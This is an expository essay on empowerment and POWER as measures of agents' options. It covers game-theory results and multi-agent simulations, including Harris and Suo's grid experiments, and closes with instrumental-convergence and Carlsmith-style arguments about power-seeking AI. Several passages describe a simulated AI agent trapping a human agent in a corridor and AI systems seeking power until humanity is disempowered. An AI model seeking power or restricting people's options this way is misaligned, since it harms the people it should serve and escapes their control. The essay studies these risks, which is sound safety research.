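For example, suppose Sally and Bob each have 50 litres of petrol, and a joint project would give her 10 more and him 30 more. Sally wants only petrol and doesn't care how much Bob has. If she can keep what she gains, she should accept, because 60 litres is better than 50.

Now suppose there is a chance p that they will later fight, and that whoever has more petrol wins the fight and takes everything. If she refuses the project, they remain equal and she gets 50 litres on average, with or without a fight. If she accepts, she keeps 60 litres when there is no fight and loses everything when there is one, so she gets 60(1 − p) litres on average. This is less than 50 if p is greater than one in six, and she should then turn down a project that would make them both richer, although her preferences haven't changed.

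The result also depends on how much having more petrol helps in the fight. If each side's chance of winning were proportional to its petrol, Sally would have a 60 in 140 chance of taking all 140 litres. Her expected total would be 60 litres, so she should accept the project even if a fight is certain. But if they were fighting over a prize of fixed size instead of each other's petrol, her chance of winning would fall from 50% to about 43%, and the project would give her nothing to make up for it.

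With more than two agents, falling behind one of them matters less. If ten people start with 50 litres each, the project puts Sally behind Bob but ahead of the other eight, and she may be more worried about one of those eight than about Bob.

She could also protect her petrol by storing it in a shed that Bob can't break into, however much he has. She could then safely accept the project. She lost three bits to the lock on the bridge, but a lock on the shed would let both of them gain.

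## What happens when every agent maximises its own empowerment?

The drivers, fishermen and contestants in the earlier examples wanted particular things, and their empowerment rose or fell as a side effect. Suppose instead that every agent acts only to raise its own empowerment. Capdepuy tried this in small simulated worlds, and Salge and colleagues summarise the results. In some worlds, as in a zero-sum game, one agent could gain empowerment only if the other lost it. In others, selfish agents all ended up with high empowerment. In the rest, the agents' strategies settled into intricate arrangements similar to Nash equilibria. When Salge and colleagues wrote, nobody had found a formal rule for which worlds lead to which outcome.

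Capdepuy's example of a contest works like a machine with two settings, one favouring Sally and one favouring Bob. In Sally's setting, her choice decides the machine's next setting eight times in ten if Bob leaves her alone. If he meddles, her choice decides it only seven times in ten, and the machine is more likely to switch to his setting. In Bob's setting, the roles are reversed. If neither meddles, each has nearly 0.15 bits of empowerment on average. If only Bob meddles, he has about 0.17 bits and Sally about 0.05. Each does better by meddling whatever the other does, so in the only Nash equilibrium both meddle, and each has about 0.06 bits. Both would have more than twice as much if neither meddled, so even this contest is not constant-sum.

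In another of Capdepuy's worlds, both agents have more control in the same setting. This world has four equilibria, which give each agent between 0.16 and 0.50 bits. The best equilibrium reaches the highest possible value, but selfish agents could also get stuck in one of the others.

A third world is a mountain with six levels. An agent at the top can climb down to any level, so height gives it options. An agent climbing alone gains a level one time in ten, but with help from a partner just above it succeeds seven times in ten. When Capdepuy searched for policies that maximised the pair's combined empowerment, the agents usually reached 1.55 bits each. When each agent improved its own policy in turn, the pair cycled through worse solutions, such as 0.66 and 1.10 bits each. Capdepuy suspected that the agents didn't account for the value of helping because they looked only one step ahead,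 though the search method may also have contributed.

### Everyone else as noise

Capdepuy could test nearly every policy in the two small worlds because they had so few states. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for larger groups and for bodies that move continuously. Each agent has a limited power budget for its actions and a sensor that determines which part of its own future it tries to control.

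At each moment, the method predicts where the whole system would go if no agent did anything. It then calculates how a small push by each agent would change every agent's state at the end of a fixed planning period. With three agents, this gives nine sets of effects, three on the agents' own futures and six on each other's. The method treats these effects as linear, so doubling a push doubles its effect.

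An agent's noise is then its sensor error plus the effect of the other agents' pushes on the part of its future that it senses. This is the same interference as in Sally and Bob's phone calls, except that each agent may have several ways to influence its future, some noisier than others. It has to divide its power among them to get the most information through.

The best division of power comes from a procedure called water-filling, which treats power like water poured into a tank whose floor is higher where there is more noise. If Sally has 4 units of power and two radio bands, with noise of 1 on the first and 3 on the second, the water rises to level 4. She therefore puts 3 units on the first band and 1 on the second, which gives her about 1.21 bits, compared with 1.16 if she put everything on the first band.

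Now suppose Bob has the same power, but his first band has noise of 3 and his second has noise of 1. Half of each speaker's power on a band also reaches the other's listener on that band. The speakers take turns working out the best way to divide their power between the two bands, given the other's current division.

| | Sally's power on each band | Bob's power on each band |
|---|---|---|
| Sally starts | 3 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
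| Bob responds | 3 and 1 | 0.5 and 3.5 |
| Sally responds | 3.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 3.5 |
| Bob responds | 3.75 and 0.25 | 0.125 and 3.875 |
| After many rounds | 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 |

Repeating these responses until nothing changes is called iterative water-filling, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. Here Sally and Bob end up on separate bands with 1.16 bits each, without having agreed to separate. Under certain conditions, the procedure reaches the same equilibrium wherever it starts.

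These divisions of power only measure the agents' empowerment in the current state. To act, each agent chooses the action that would most increase its empowerment in the next state, assuming that all the others do nothing. All the agents then act, and each repeats the calculation in the new state. Shah and colleagues call agents that follow this rule egoistic. An altruistic agent instead chooses the action that would most increase another agent's empowerment. Increasing another agent's empowerment is different from trying to influence that agent, which might reduce its control.

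The calculation takes much more computing in large groups, because the number of effects between agents grows with the square of the group's size. But Shah and colleagues found that in their simulated flock the effects shrank to almost nothing with distance, so an agent could ignore all but its neighbours.

### Two pendulums and a tendon

In the simplest experiment, two agents each control a pendulum by twisting its hinge. An elastic tendon joins the tips, so each pendulum pulls on the other. Each agent senses only its own pendulum's angle and looks 1.3 seconds ahead.

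A pendulum gives an agent the most control when it is balanced upright, because a small nudge then decides which way it falls. Suppose a typical nudge and the sensor's typical error are both 1 degree. If the pendulum hangs down and friction shrinks the nudge's effect to an eighth of a degree by the end of the planning period, the nudge carries about 0.01 bits. If the pendulum is upright and the effect grows to 8 degrees, the nudge carries about 3 bits. Both agents therefore try to get their pendulums upright.

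Shah and colleagues varied the maximum torque, or twisting force, available to each agent. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, while the tendon kept the weaker agent's pendulum from rising. The stronger agent maximises only its own empowerment, so the weaker agent's loss is a side effect of the stronger one's balancing.

When the agents had similar strength, both pendulums could end up upright together. Each agent then usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent in an unequal pair. Because these pairs had different torque limits, the comparison doesn't show that an agent in an equal pair would gain by pinning its partner. With less than about 0.5 units of torque, neither agent got its pendulum upright by acting egoistically.

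The researchers then made the right-hand agent altruistic, so that it acted to raise the left-hand agent's empowerment. The left-hand pendulum reached the upright position over a much wider range of torque limits, including some at which its agent was too weak to raise it alone. The stronger the helper, the weaker the left-hand agent could be and still have its pendulum raised. The helper lifted the pendulum through the same tendon that had let a strong agent hold a weak one down.

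### A flock that splits

The second experiment uses a model of flocking that Tamás Vicsek and colleagues introduced in 1995. Agents move at constant speed, and each tends to turn towards the average direction of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues simulated 125 of these agents and let each also adjust how fast it turned. Each agent sensed only its own heading.

The order parameter measures how well a flock is aligned. It is the length of the average of the agents' headings, with each heading treated as an arrow of length one, so it is 1 if every agent heads the same way and 0 if the headings cancel out. When the agents didn't steer, the order parameter rose towards 1 and their average empowerment steadily fell. Once an agent's neighbours all head in the same direction, they pull it back if it turns away.

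When the agents steered to raise their own empowerment, it stayed much higher and the order parameter stayed near 0. The flock was still organised, however. From random headings, the agents formed threads and then a band that wrapped around the simulated space, whose opposite edges join. Within the band, they moved in two opposing streams.

A likely reason is that neighbours pull on an agent's heading much as gravity pulls on a pendulum. When an agent is heading the same way as its neighbours, any turn it makes soon fades, as a hanging pendulum's swing does. When it is heading directly against them, the pulls to the left and right balance, but a slight turn grows, as it does for an upright pendulum. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since agents well inside a stream mostly have neighbours heading the same way.

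In a variant with 100 agents, one was an egoistic leader and the other 99 acted to raise the leader's empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose. The 99 aligned with each other, and the leader moved in the opposite direction. This alignment was the same state that had made the unsteered flock lose control, and the 99 gave up their own freedom of direction so that the leader could differ from them.

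### Flocks that stay together

A related rule produced the opposite behaviour seven years earlier. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) simulated 50 agents that try to keep as many different future views open as possible. The agents are discs that move on an endless plane and exert no forces on each other. At each step, an agent can carry straight on at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees left or right.

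Each agent has a ring of 40 light sensors. A sensor reads dark if other discs block more than half of its field of view, and light otherwise. Before moving, the agent considers every sequence of moves it could make over the next four steps, assuming that the others keep going straight at normal speed. It counts the distinct views that could follow each of its five possible first moves and picks the move with the highest count. If a path leads to a collision, the agent counts no views from that point on.

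This rule is close to maximising empowerment in a world without chance, except that the agent counts the views along the way as well as at the end.

The agents flew as a compact flock with an order parameter of about 0.98, within 1% of a typical value for flocks of starlings. They collided between 100 and 1,000 times less often than in a control comparison. Their sensors were split roughly evenly between light and dark, which allows the most variety. The rule does not specify alignment or staying together. *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023) reports that a related principle also produces alignment, cohesion and a similar balance of light and dark.

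The agents stay together because an agent alone on the plane would see only light whatever it did, so it would have only one possible view. They align because neighbours heading elsewhere would soon be out of sight, while neighbours flying alongside stay close enough for each move to change the view. Moving in this very orderly way gives the agents the most variety in their future views.

The flock became less stable if the agents looked fewer than four steps ahead, and it broke into groups if they started too far apart or facing in too many directions. It also depends on what the agents expect of each other. In another version, they expected the others to steer towards a given level of alignment, and the flock fell apart if that level was below about 0.9.

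### What the agents sense

Shah and colleagues' agents sense their own heading, whereas Charlesworth and Turner's sense the agents around them. If Charlesworth and Turner's agents sensed only their own heading, they would have no reason to flock. No force pulls on them, so they could turn just as freely alone as in a group, and a neighbour could only get in the way.

The two studies also differ in their physics. In the Vicsek model, neighbours pull an agent's heading towards their own, so alignment reduces the agent's control. On Charlesworth and Turner's plane, alignment doesn't reduce control, and it keeps the neighbours in view. Nobody has changed only the sensors, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference they cause. In the 2007 study by Capdepuy and colleagues, the agents that formed clusters also sensed only their neighbours.

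Sensing more doesn't necessarily give better results. The agent that made five moves on an open grid had about 5.9 bits of empowerment. If it could also sense every move it had made, it could distinguish all 3,125 of its move sequences and would have about 11.6 bits. It would have just as much in a locked cell, where every move failed, so it would have no reason to leave. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who had to work through limited human figures to do anything meaningful. Empowerment would also stop reflecting rivalry, since Bob could lock every door without lowering Sally's empowerment.

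Researchers therefore have to choose which parts of the world count towards an agent's empowerment. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent to maximise its empowerment in Crafter, a survival game. They measured its control over the items it carried but left out its health and hunger, because otherwise it could gain empowerment by learning to make itself less healthy at will. The agent learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

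The choice of what an agent's sensor includes also affects whether agents compete. Each pendulum agent counts only its own angle, so the other agent matters to it only as a disturbance or a support. If its sensor included the other's angle, being able to move the other pendulum would also count towards its own empowerment, and both agents would want control of that pendulum. Shah and colleagues note that empowerment could measure influence over others in this way, but leave that for later work.

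### Replies and goals

Two features of Shah and colleagues' method limit how far its results extend. Its linear approximation is accurate for small pushes, so it is least reliable when agents are strong enough to take the system far from where it would have gone by itself. The method also treats other agents inconsistently. It counts their actions as noise when it measures an agent's empowerment, but assumes they do nothing when it selects that agent's action.

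An agent that expects the others to do nothing can't anticipate their replies, so it can't threaten them, make a deal, or hold back to get them to do the same. The pendulum example therefore doesn't show whether a weak agent could bargain its way out of being pinned, or whether a strong one would find it worthwhile to help in return for something.

These agents also have no goals besides empowerment. Shah and colleagues suggest that a group whose members all have high empowerment may be easier to steer towards an outside goal, but they haven't tested this. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) combines a related measure with a task. Cooperating agents performed better when they were rewarded for being able to influence each other's next actions, in addition to receiving a shared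 reward for the task.

A group can break up when its members have different goals. In *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, Turley and Turner (2026) gave some members of a similar 50-agent flock a preferred direction, while the rest sought only to keep their options open. Half of the agents with a preference favoured a direction to the left of the flock's initial course, and the other half one equally far to the right.

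The flock stayed whole when the preferences were weak or the two directions were close together. As the preferences grew stronger or the angle between the directions widened, the agents with preferences left and took some of the others with them, sometimes splitting the flock in two. Agents with very strong preferences left whether or not anyone followed. The agents without preferences usually did best by staying with the group, where they had more views to choose from.

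Turley and Turner then made every agent also tend to match the direction of its four nearest neighbours. The flock held together better, and a single agent with a preference rarely left. Groups of five with the same preference broke away much more easily than groups of three, probably because all four of an agent's nearest neighbours could then share its preference. Strengthening the tendency to match helped only up to a point. Beyond that, it outweighed the agents' interest in keeping their options open, which had kept them together, and the flock could split into several well-aligned groups.

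## Must agents with different goals lose power to each other?

When members of Turley and Turner's flock wanted to go in different directions, some left, but none tried to hold another back. Agents with different goals might fight over the means of achieving them. A 2021 theorem and a series of 2022 experiments bear on whether they must do so. Both use POWER instead of empowerment because POWER takes into account what agents might want.

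### POWER against given strategies

Turner and colleagues defined POWER for a single agent. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, who posted it under the names midco and TurnTrout, extended the definition to several agents who act at the same time. Suppose Sally is one of them. Take everyone else's strategies as given, including how often they choose each action. For each goal that Sally might have, find the action that would bring her the highest expected reward. Her POWER is the average of these rewards over her possible goals:

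POWER(Sally) = E [ max over actions of her expected reward, given her goal and the others' strategies ].

An agent's POWER depends on the best she could do, not on what she does, so her own strategy doesn't affect it. The other agents' strategies can affect it greatly. On a team project, Sally's POWER is highest if her teammates do whatever suits her, and lowest if they sabotage whatever she attempts. Stavrianos and Turner focus on a case in between, where the team's strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

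In the game of matching pennies, for example, Sally and Bob each show one side of a penny at the same moment. If the sides match, Sally wins 1 from Bob, and if they differ, he wins 1 from her, so the payoffs always add up to zero. Each player has only one goal, so there is no need to average over goals.

If Bob shows heads half the time, Sally wins and loses equally often whatever she does, so her POWER is 0. If he shows heads 80% of the time, her POWER is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, because she could get that on average by always showing heads. If she also shows heads 80% of the time, Bob's POWER is 0.6 too, because he could always show tails. Their POWERs then add up to 1.2, even though the game's payoffs add up to zero.

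Stavrianos and Turner prove that in a constant-sum game, the sum of the players' POWERs is at least the constant total of their payoffs, and equals it exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A player's POWER is the most they could get by changing only their own strategy, so it is at least what they do get. Summed over all players, POWER is therefore at least the constant. The two totals are equal only if no player could do better by changing their own strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

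When both players show heads 80% of the time, the pennies match 68% of the time, so Sally gets 0.36 on average and Bob gets −0.36. She could gain 0.24 by always showing heads, and he could gain 0.96 by always showing tails. These possible gains add up to the whole 1.2. But if both switch, the pennies never match, and Bob wins every time. Each POWER figure assumes that the other player's strategy stays the same, so the players can't both reach their figures at once.

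### Is the theorem obvious?

Adam Shimi, commenting on the post, called the result "pretty obvious", because when someone gets better at a constant-sum game, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had expected total POWER to stay constant however people played, and was surprised to find that it didn't. He was also pleased to have proved an intuitive idea about conflict with the same notion of POWER he had used for single agents. After rereading the proof, Shimi said he was a bit more excited about the definition.

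Game theorists already had the inequality in another form, and the new part was interpreting it as a fact about power. They measure how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium by adding up what each player could gain by switching alone. *ApproxED* (2023) notes that this sum is never negative and is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for learning in games, gives a formula for two-player constant-sum games. It adds the two players' best possible payoffs against each other's current strategies, subtracts the constant and halves the result. If each player has only one goal, this is total POWER minus the constant, divided by two, which is 0.6 for the players who show heads 80% of the time.

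Daniel Kokotajlo raised an odd consequence of that interpretation in another comment. Total POWER is higher the worse everyone plays, although bad play makes nobody better off overall in a constant-sum game. He suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner answered that this would be misleading because it would make a quantity that varies look constant.

Turner had earlier considered a different definition, the reward a player could secure even if everyone else played to minimize it. In matching pennies, this is 0 for each player however they actually play. In any two-player constant-sum game with one goal each, these guaranteed rewards add up to the constant, so bad play doesn't inflate the total. But they leave out what Sally could gain by exploiting an opponent who nearly always shows heads. Turner's later definition includes that gain, although the total can then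 be more than the players could collect together.

Neither version fully covers the power that comes from committing first. Turner mentions the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel has fewer options, but forces the other driver to swerve.

### Winning together

If the rules change so that Sally and Bob each win 1 when the pennies match and each lose 1 when they don't, their interests become identical, but their POWERs stay the same.

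| How often both show heads | POWER of each | Payoffs if Bob wants a mismatch (Sally, Bob) | Payoffs if both want a match (Sally, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.36, −0.36 | 0.36, 0.36 |
| Always | 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

POWER at a given moment therefore doesn't show whether two players are rivals. The games differ in what happens as the players improve. If Bob wants a mismatch, he will stop showing heads to a player who always shows heads, and the only equilibrium is for both to toss their coins, which gives each a POWER of 0. If both want a match, always showing heads is an equilibrium, and each player has a POWER of 1 and receives a payoff of 1.

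Players with identical rewards can be in an equilibrium where their total POWER is below the maximum, although Stavrianos and Turner suspected that identical rewards maximize it. If both players want their coins to match but both toss them, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They are therefore in equilibrium, but their total POWER is 0 instead of 2. They have the same goal but have failed to coordinate, like the agents that all chose the same server.

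### What the fixed total assumes

For any game in which each player has one goal,

total POWER = total payoff + what the players could gain by switching alone, added together.

As players improve, the last term shrinks towards zero. In a constant-sum game the total payoff can't change, so total POWER must fall to that constant. In other games the total payoff can rise or fall, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

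In the earlier example, two people compete for a prize worth 100, and training costs 20. If neither trains, each has a POWER of 80, because either could win for certain by training alone. Total POWER is 160, which is the 100 they receive plus the 30 that each could gain. If both train, each has a POWER of 30, and the total is 60. Better play has reduced total POWER even though the game isn't constant-sum. With swimming lessons, by contrast, each person could learn to swim and gain 30 whatever the other does, so each has a POWER of 30 throughout.

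*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) shows that any two-player game is the sum of a zero-sum game and a game in which the players have identical interests. The shared part of each outcome is the average of the two payoffs, and what remains for each player is equal and opposite. If only Sally trains for the prize, the payoffs are 80 and 0, so the shared part is 40 and the opposed part is +40 for her and −40 for Bob. The shared part is 50 if neither trains and 30 if both do. A game is constant-sum only if its shared part is the same for every outcome, which means the players have nothing to gain or lose together.

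The premise also excludes most cases in which agents merely have different goals. If Sally's payoff for some outcome changed and Bob's did not, their total would change and the game would no longer be constant-sum. In a two-player constant-sum game, any change in Sally's goal must therefore come with an equal and opposite change in Bob's. The theorem doesn't apply to two people whose goals are unrelated.

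Each player gets the same expected payoff at every equilibrium of a two-player constant-sum game, so a player at equilibrium can gain only if the situation changes. Suppose Bob acquires a mirror that shows him Sally's coin half the time before he plays. When he sees it he wins, and otherwise both still do best to toss their coins. His POWER rises from 0 to 0.5 and hers falls from 0 to −0.5, which is the exchange people have in mind when they say that one agent's power comes at another's expense. The theorem is titled "Conservation of power in constant-sum games" in the copy of Stavrianos's article on Turner's website, but POWER is conserved only if the players are at equilibrium both before and after the change.

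Stavrianos and Turner proposed power-scarcity as a general principle, meaning that when one player gains POWER, another tends to lose some. They also observed that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter, and linked this to the catastrophic convergence conjecture, the idea that sufficiently advanced agents fight over resources. When a commenter asked whether the principle holds outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos said they had conjectured that it does but had proved only a limiting case.

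### How opposed are two agents?

A general result would need a measure of how closely the players' goals agree. Stavrianos went on to propose one, again with Turner as mentor. It compares three amounts, each at least as large as the one before:

- what the players actually get in total
- the most they could get in total
- the sum of each player's own best outcome.

The difference between the first two is what the players lose by coordinating badly. Stavrianos measured misalignment by the difference between the last two, which is what the players would lose even with perfect coordination, because they can't all get what they want at once.

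| Game | Total at equilibrium | Best possible total | Sum of each player's best | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming lessons | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Training for the prize | 60 | 100 | 160 | 60 |
| Pennies, Bob wants a mismatch | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pennies, both want a match | 0 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The follow-up left open how misalignment relates to POWER, but one connection follows from the definitions if each player has a single goal. At a Nash equilibrium, total POWER equals the total payoff, which can't exceed the best possible total. Total POWER must therefore fall short of the sum of the players' best possible payoffs by at least the misalignment. In the contest for the prize, it falls short by 100, of which 60 is due to misalignment and 40 to wasteful training. So if players have conflicting interests, they can't all have as much POWER at equilibrium as each would have if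 the others did what that player wanted. One player's gain still need not be another's loss, because both could benefit from the 40 they waste.

The measure is flawed because it counts outcomes that would never happen. If the contest had one more outcome, in which Sally takes 1,000 from Bob only if he agrees, he would never agree, yet misalignment would rise from 60 to 980. The measure also depends on units. Counting the prize in half-coins would double the misalignment, so the score of 2 for matching pennies doesn't mean that those players are less opposed than the contestants.

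*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), which concerns people who act through agents, sets out requirements for a better measure. Rewriting the payoffs without changing the players' preferences should not change it. Two players should count as perfectly aligned only if their preferences are identical, and as perfectly misaligned only if they are opposite. The measure should also keep alignment separate from capability, so that any degree of one can occur with any degree of the other. Total POWER mixes the two, since it can rise either because the players share goals or because they make mistakes.

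### A human who stands still

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo ran experiments on the case the theorem leaves out, agents whose goals are unrelated. In Harris and Suo (2022), *Instrumental convergence*, and the work that led up to it, one simulated agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI, and both move around a grid at the same time. Each has a reward function that assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every situation.

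For each of many reward functions, the human agent first learns the policy that would earn it the most reward if the AI agent moved at random. Harris and Suo then freeze that policy, and the AI agent learns the policy that earns the most of its own reward against the frozen human. They chose this order because they expect a powerful AI to learn so much faster than people that people's behavior would hardly change while it learns. They compare this to how much faster people learn than evolve.

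They then calculated both agents' POWER from every pair of starting positions. The AI agent's POWER is the most reward it can expect while the human agent's policy stays fixed, averaged over reward functions. The human agent's POWER is the reward its old policy gets once the AI agent has adapted, so it is not a maximum, unlike POWER in the work of Turner and colleagues or of Stavrianos and Turner.

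On a 3 by 3 grid where the agents could share a square, there were 81 pairs of positions. When the agents always had the same rewards, their POWERs were identical in every pair, so the correlation was 1. The human agent had slightly more POWER when the AI agent was in the centre and the human in a corner than when they swapped places (0.921 against 0.914). The AI agent was better at pursuing their common goal, so its freedom of movement was worth more to the human than the human's own.

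When the agents' rewards were unrelated, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5. The AI agent had the most POWER in the centre, almost regardless of where the human was. The human agent also had the most POWER in the centre, but it had less when the AI agent had more options. Harris and Suo call this instrumental misalignment by default, because positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, even though their goals weren't opposed.

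They then gave the agents identical rewards in some fraction of cases and unrelated rewards in the rest. This fraction equals the correlation between the agents' rewards, and the POWER correlation reached zero when it was about 0.2. Other ways of mixing the two cases would give a different threshold. They also warn that correlation is a crude measure of agreement, since two sets of goals could be closely correlated overall while the AI's best outcomes were among the human's worst.

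### Trapped in a corridor

The second grid was a maze with 31 open cells, including junctions, corridors and dead ends. The researchers compared short-sighted agents, for which each step of delay cuts a reward's value to a tenth, with far-sighted ones, for which a reward 69 steps away keeps half its value. All rewards were unrelated. They also tested a rule that agents cannot overlap, so an agent standing in a corridor blocks it.

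| Agents | POWER correlation if they can overlap | POWER correlation if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

By this measure, blocking made the short-sighted agents' interests less opposed. Agents standing next to each other cut off some of each other's moves and so lost POWER, which gave both a reason to avoid those positions. Harris and Suo describe this as collaboration, but the human agent's POWER fell in the positions they highlight. Blocking reduced it from 0.680 to 0.640 with the AI agent next to it in a corridor, and from 0.653 to 0.651 with the AI agent further off at a junction. The correlation measures whether the two agents favour the same positions, not how much POWER either has.

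For far-sighted agents, blocking had the opposite effect, which the researchers traced to a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. If the human agent was inside it and the AI agent was two steps from the exit, the AI agent could get there first and shut the human agent in. The human agent's POWER was much lower in the two cells where this could happen, and the AI agent's POWER was highest in those same situations.

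The corridor works like the bridge with Bob's gatehouse, except that the AI agent has to stay at the exit itself to keep the human in, so it gives up its own freedom to go elsewhere. This may be why only far-sighted agents gained from controlling the chokepoint. Harris and Suo noticed that the advantage appeared rather suddenly as they raised the discount factor above about 0.9, where a reward seven steps away counts for roughly half as much as an immediate one. They had not expected this, and they present it as an informal observation.

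### Where the rivalry comes from

The agents in the first maze and on the small grid couldn't block each other, use anything up or take anything away. It therefore isn't obvious how one agent's options could have harmed the other, even though these results seem to show that agents with unrelated goals will compete by default.

The harm came from how Harris and Suo assigned rewards. They drew a separate random reward for each pair of positions rather than for each cell, so the human agent's reward for standing in the centre while the AI agent stood in a corner was unrelated to its reward for standing in the centre while the AI agent stood beside it. They explain in a footnote that whenever one agent moved, the other faced a completely different set of rewards.

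A smaller example separates the effects. Sally and Bob live in separate houses, and neither can enter the other's. Each has either one or two rooms to choose from. For each combination of rooms, Sally and Bob each get an independent random reward between 0 and 1. As in the experiments, Sally chooses the room that would be best for her if Bob chose at random. Bob knows her choice and picks the room that is best for him.

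| Sally's rooms | Bob's rooms | Sally's POWER | Bob's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

If Bob has only one room, Sally knows exactly what each of her rooms is worth and gets the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. If he has two, she can only compare her rooms' average rewards, and the better of the two averages has an expected value of 37/60, or about 0.62. Bob's second room lowers her POWER even though he never comes near her. Across the four cases, the correlation between their POWERs is about −0.17. The example reproduces the pattern on the grid, including that Bob's POWER doesn't depend on Sally's options.

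Now suppose Sally and Bob each care only about their own room. Sally's POWER is then 0.50 with one room and 0.67 with two, whatever Bob has, and the same goes for Bob, so the correlation is zero. Similarly, in the experiments where the agents could overlap, if each agent's rewards had depended only on its own cell, its POWER would have varied only with its own position. Since the researchers counted every pair of positions once, the correlations of −0.5, −0.54 and −0.32 would have been exactly zero.

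The frozen policy also matters. Suppose Sally still cares about Bob's room, but can work out how he will respond to each of her choices. Each of her rooms then leads to one definite combination, and she can pick the better one. Her POWER goes back up to 0.67 when she has two rooms, Bob still has 0.67 when he has two, and the correlation is again zero. In this example, Sally loses POWER to Bob only because she cares where he is and fails to foresee what he will do. On the grid, where the agents move simultaneously and keep moving, a human agent that could anticipate or adapt would probably recover some of its loss, though perhaps not all.

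In the game of chicken, a driver who can't change course has an advantage because the other driver knows this and swerves. The frozen human gets no such advantage. It settled on its policy while expecting an AI that moved at random, so it never learned to stay out of a dead end when another agent is waiting nearby.

The rivalry is partly real. People often care where others are, as Bob and Sally did when he wanted company and she wanted to be alone, and they care even more about what others do to things they share. But independent rewards for every combination are an extreme case. Under them, knowing that Sally likes the kitchen while Bob is in his garden gives no hint of whether she will like it once he goes indoors. Most people's wishes stay the same through that kind of change, so the correlations probably overstate how much unrelated goals alone would set people and machines against each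 other.

Trapping someone in a corridor physically restricts them, so a trapped human would lose options whatever the rewards were. But the AI agent may have a reason to trap the human only because its own rewards depend on where the human stands. If it cared only about its own position, it would gain little from blocking a dead end, apart from keeping the human out of its way. It might still block the corridor by chance on its way to something else, as the strong agent held down the weaker one's pendulum.

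Even a positive correlation wouldn't rule out rivalry. Harris and Suo give the example of two friends playing Minecraft, a game of mining and building. Their interests may coincide in most situations because they benefit from building together, but if one of them mines a block of gold, the other can't mine it.

Harris and Suo present their results as examples of what can happen, and say these fall far short of a systematic study. They suggest testing other kinds of rewards, since real ones are often concentrated in a few outcomes instead of spread evenly. Agents that each want a single, different thing may seldom meet, but if most of the value lies in a few places, they may all head there.

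The experiments and the theorem also treat a reward function as an agent's goal. Turner later added a warning about this to the copy of Stavrianos's article on his own website. He wrote that it misrepresents how AI systems learn, because reward signals in training adjust a system's behaviour and don't necessarily become its goals. The warning doesn't affect the theorem, which holds for whatever payoffs the players have. But it means an AI trained on rewards unrelated to people's wishes won't necessarily have the goals those rewards describe.

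More recent experiments also suggest that goals matter only where agents' situations are linked. In Farzulla (2026), *The Axiom of Consent*, learning agents in a resource-allocation task each had a set of targets that was more or less similar to the others'. When the agents affected a shared state, more similar targets reduced the shortfall in reward, which Farzulla used to measure poor coordination. When the agents learned independently on separate problems, the similarity of their targets could make no difference. Varying how much the agents shared changed how strongly the targets mattered, but Farzulla could not establish an exact rule for this. Farzulla calls the experiments exploratory and warns that goals a researcher sets up as opposites may not conflict in any state the agents can reach.

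## Does the usefulness of power mean that power-seeking agents will clash?

Harris and Suo's agents harmed each other mainly because each one's rewards depended on where the other stood. According to a better-known argument, agents will clash even if none of them cares what the others do, because they will all need the same means to pursue their different goals. The argument has three claims:

1. Power helps an agent to achieve almost any goal, so capable agents will seek it.
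2. The power they seek is rivalrous, so one agent's gain leaves less for the others.
3. Agents that seek the same rivalrous thing will come into conflict.

Any of these claims could be true even if the next one is false. Learning to swim gives Sally power without taking any from Bob, and if they both want the same petrol, they can split it.

### Why almost any goal calls for power

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives because systems would have them unless designers explicitly counteracted them. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to find the same means useful. An agent that wants to make paperclips and one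 that wants to cure a disease both do better if they stay switched on, keep their goals and have plenty of money and computing power.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) builds this into an argument about catastrophe. Its first three premises are that people will be able to build powerful AI agents by 2070, that they will have strong incentives to do so, and that agents which behave as intended will be much harder to build than agents which only look good enough to deploy. The remaining premises are that some of the misbehaving agents will seek power over people, that this will end with all of humanity disempowered, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it.

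Carlsmith is concerned with agents that plan using a model of the world good enough to recognise routes to real power. He expects people to build them mainly because they would be useful for running companies, doing science or winning wars, and he would be considerably reassured to learn that simpler systems could do these jobs. But he notes that splitting up the work doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A company could replace its chief executive with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts earnings and a third that checks whether the plans are legal. Together they would be trying to raise earnings, even though no single system would be.

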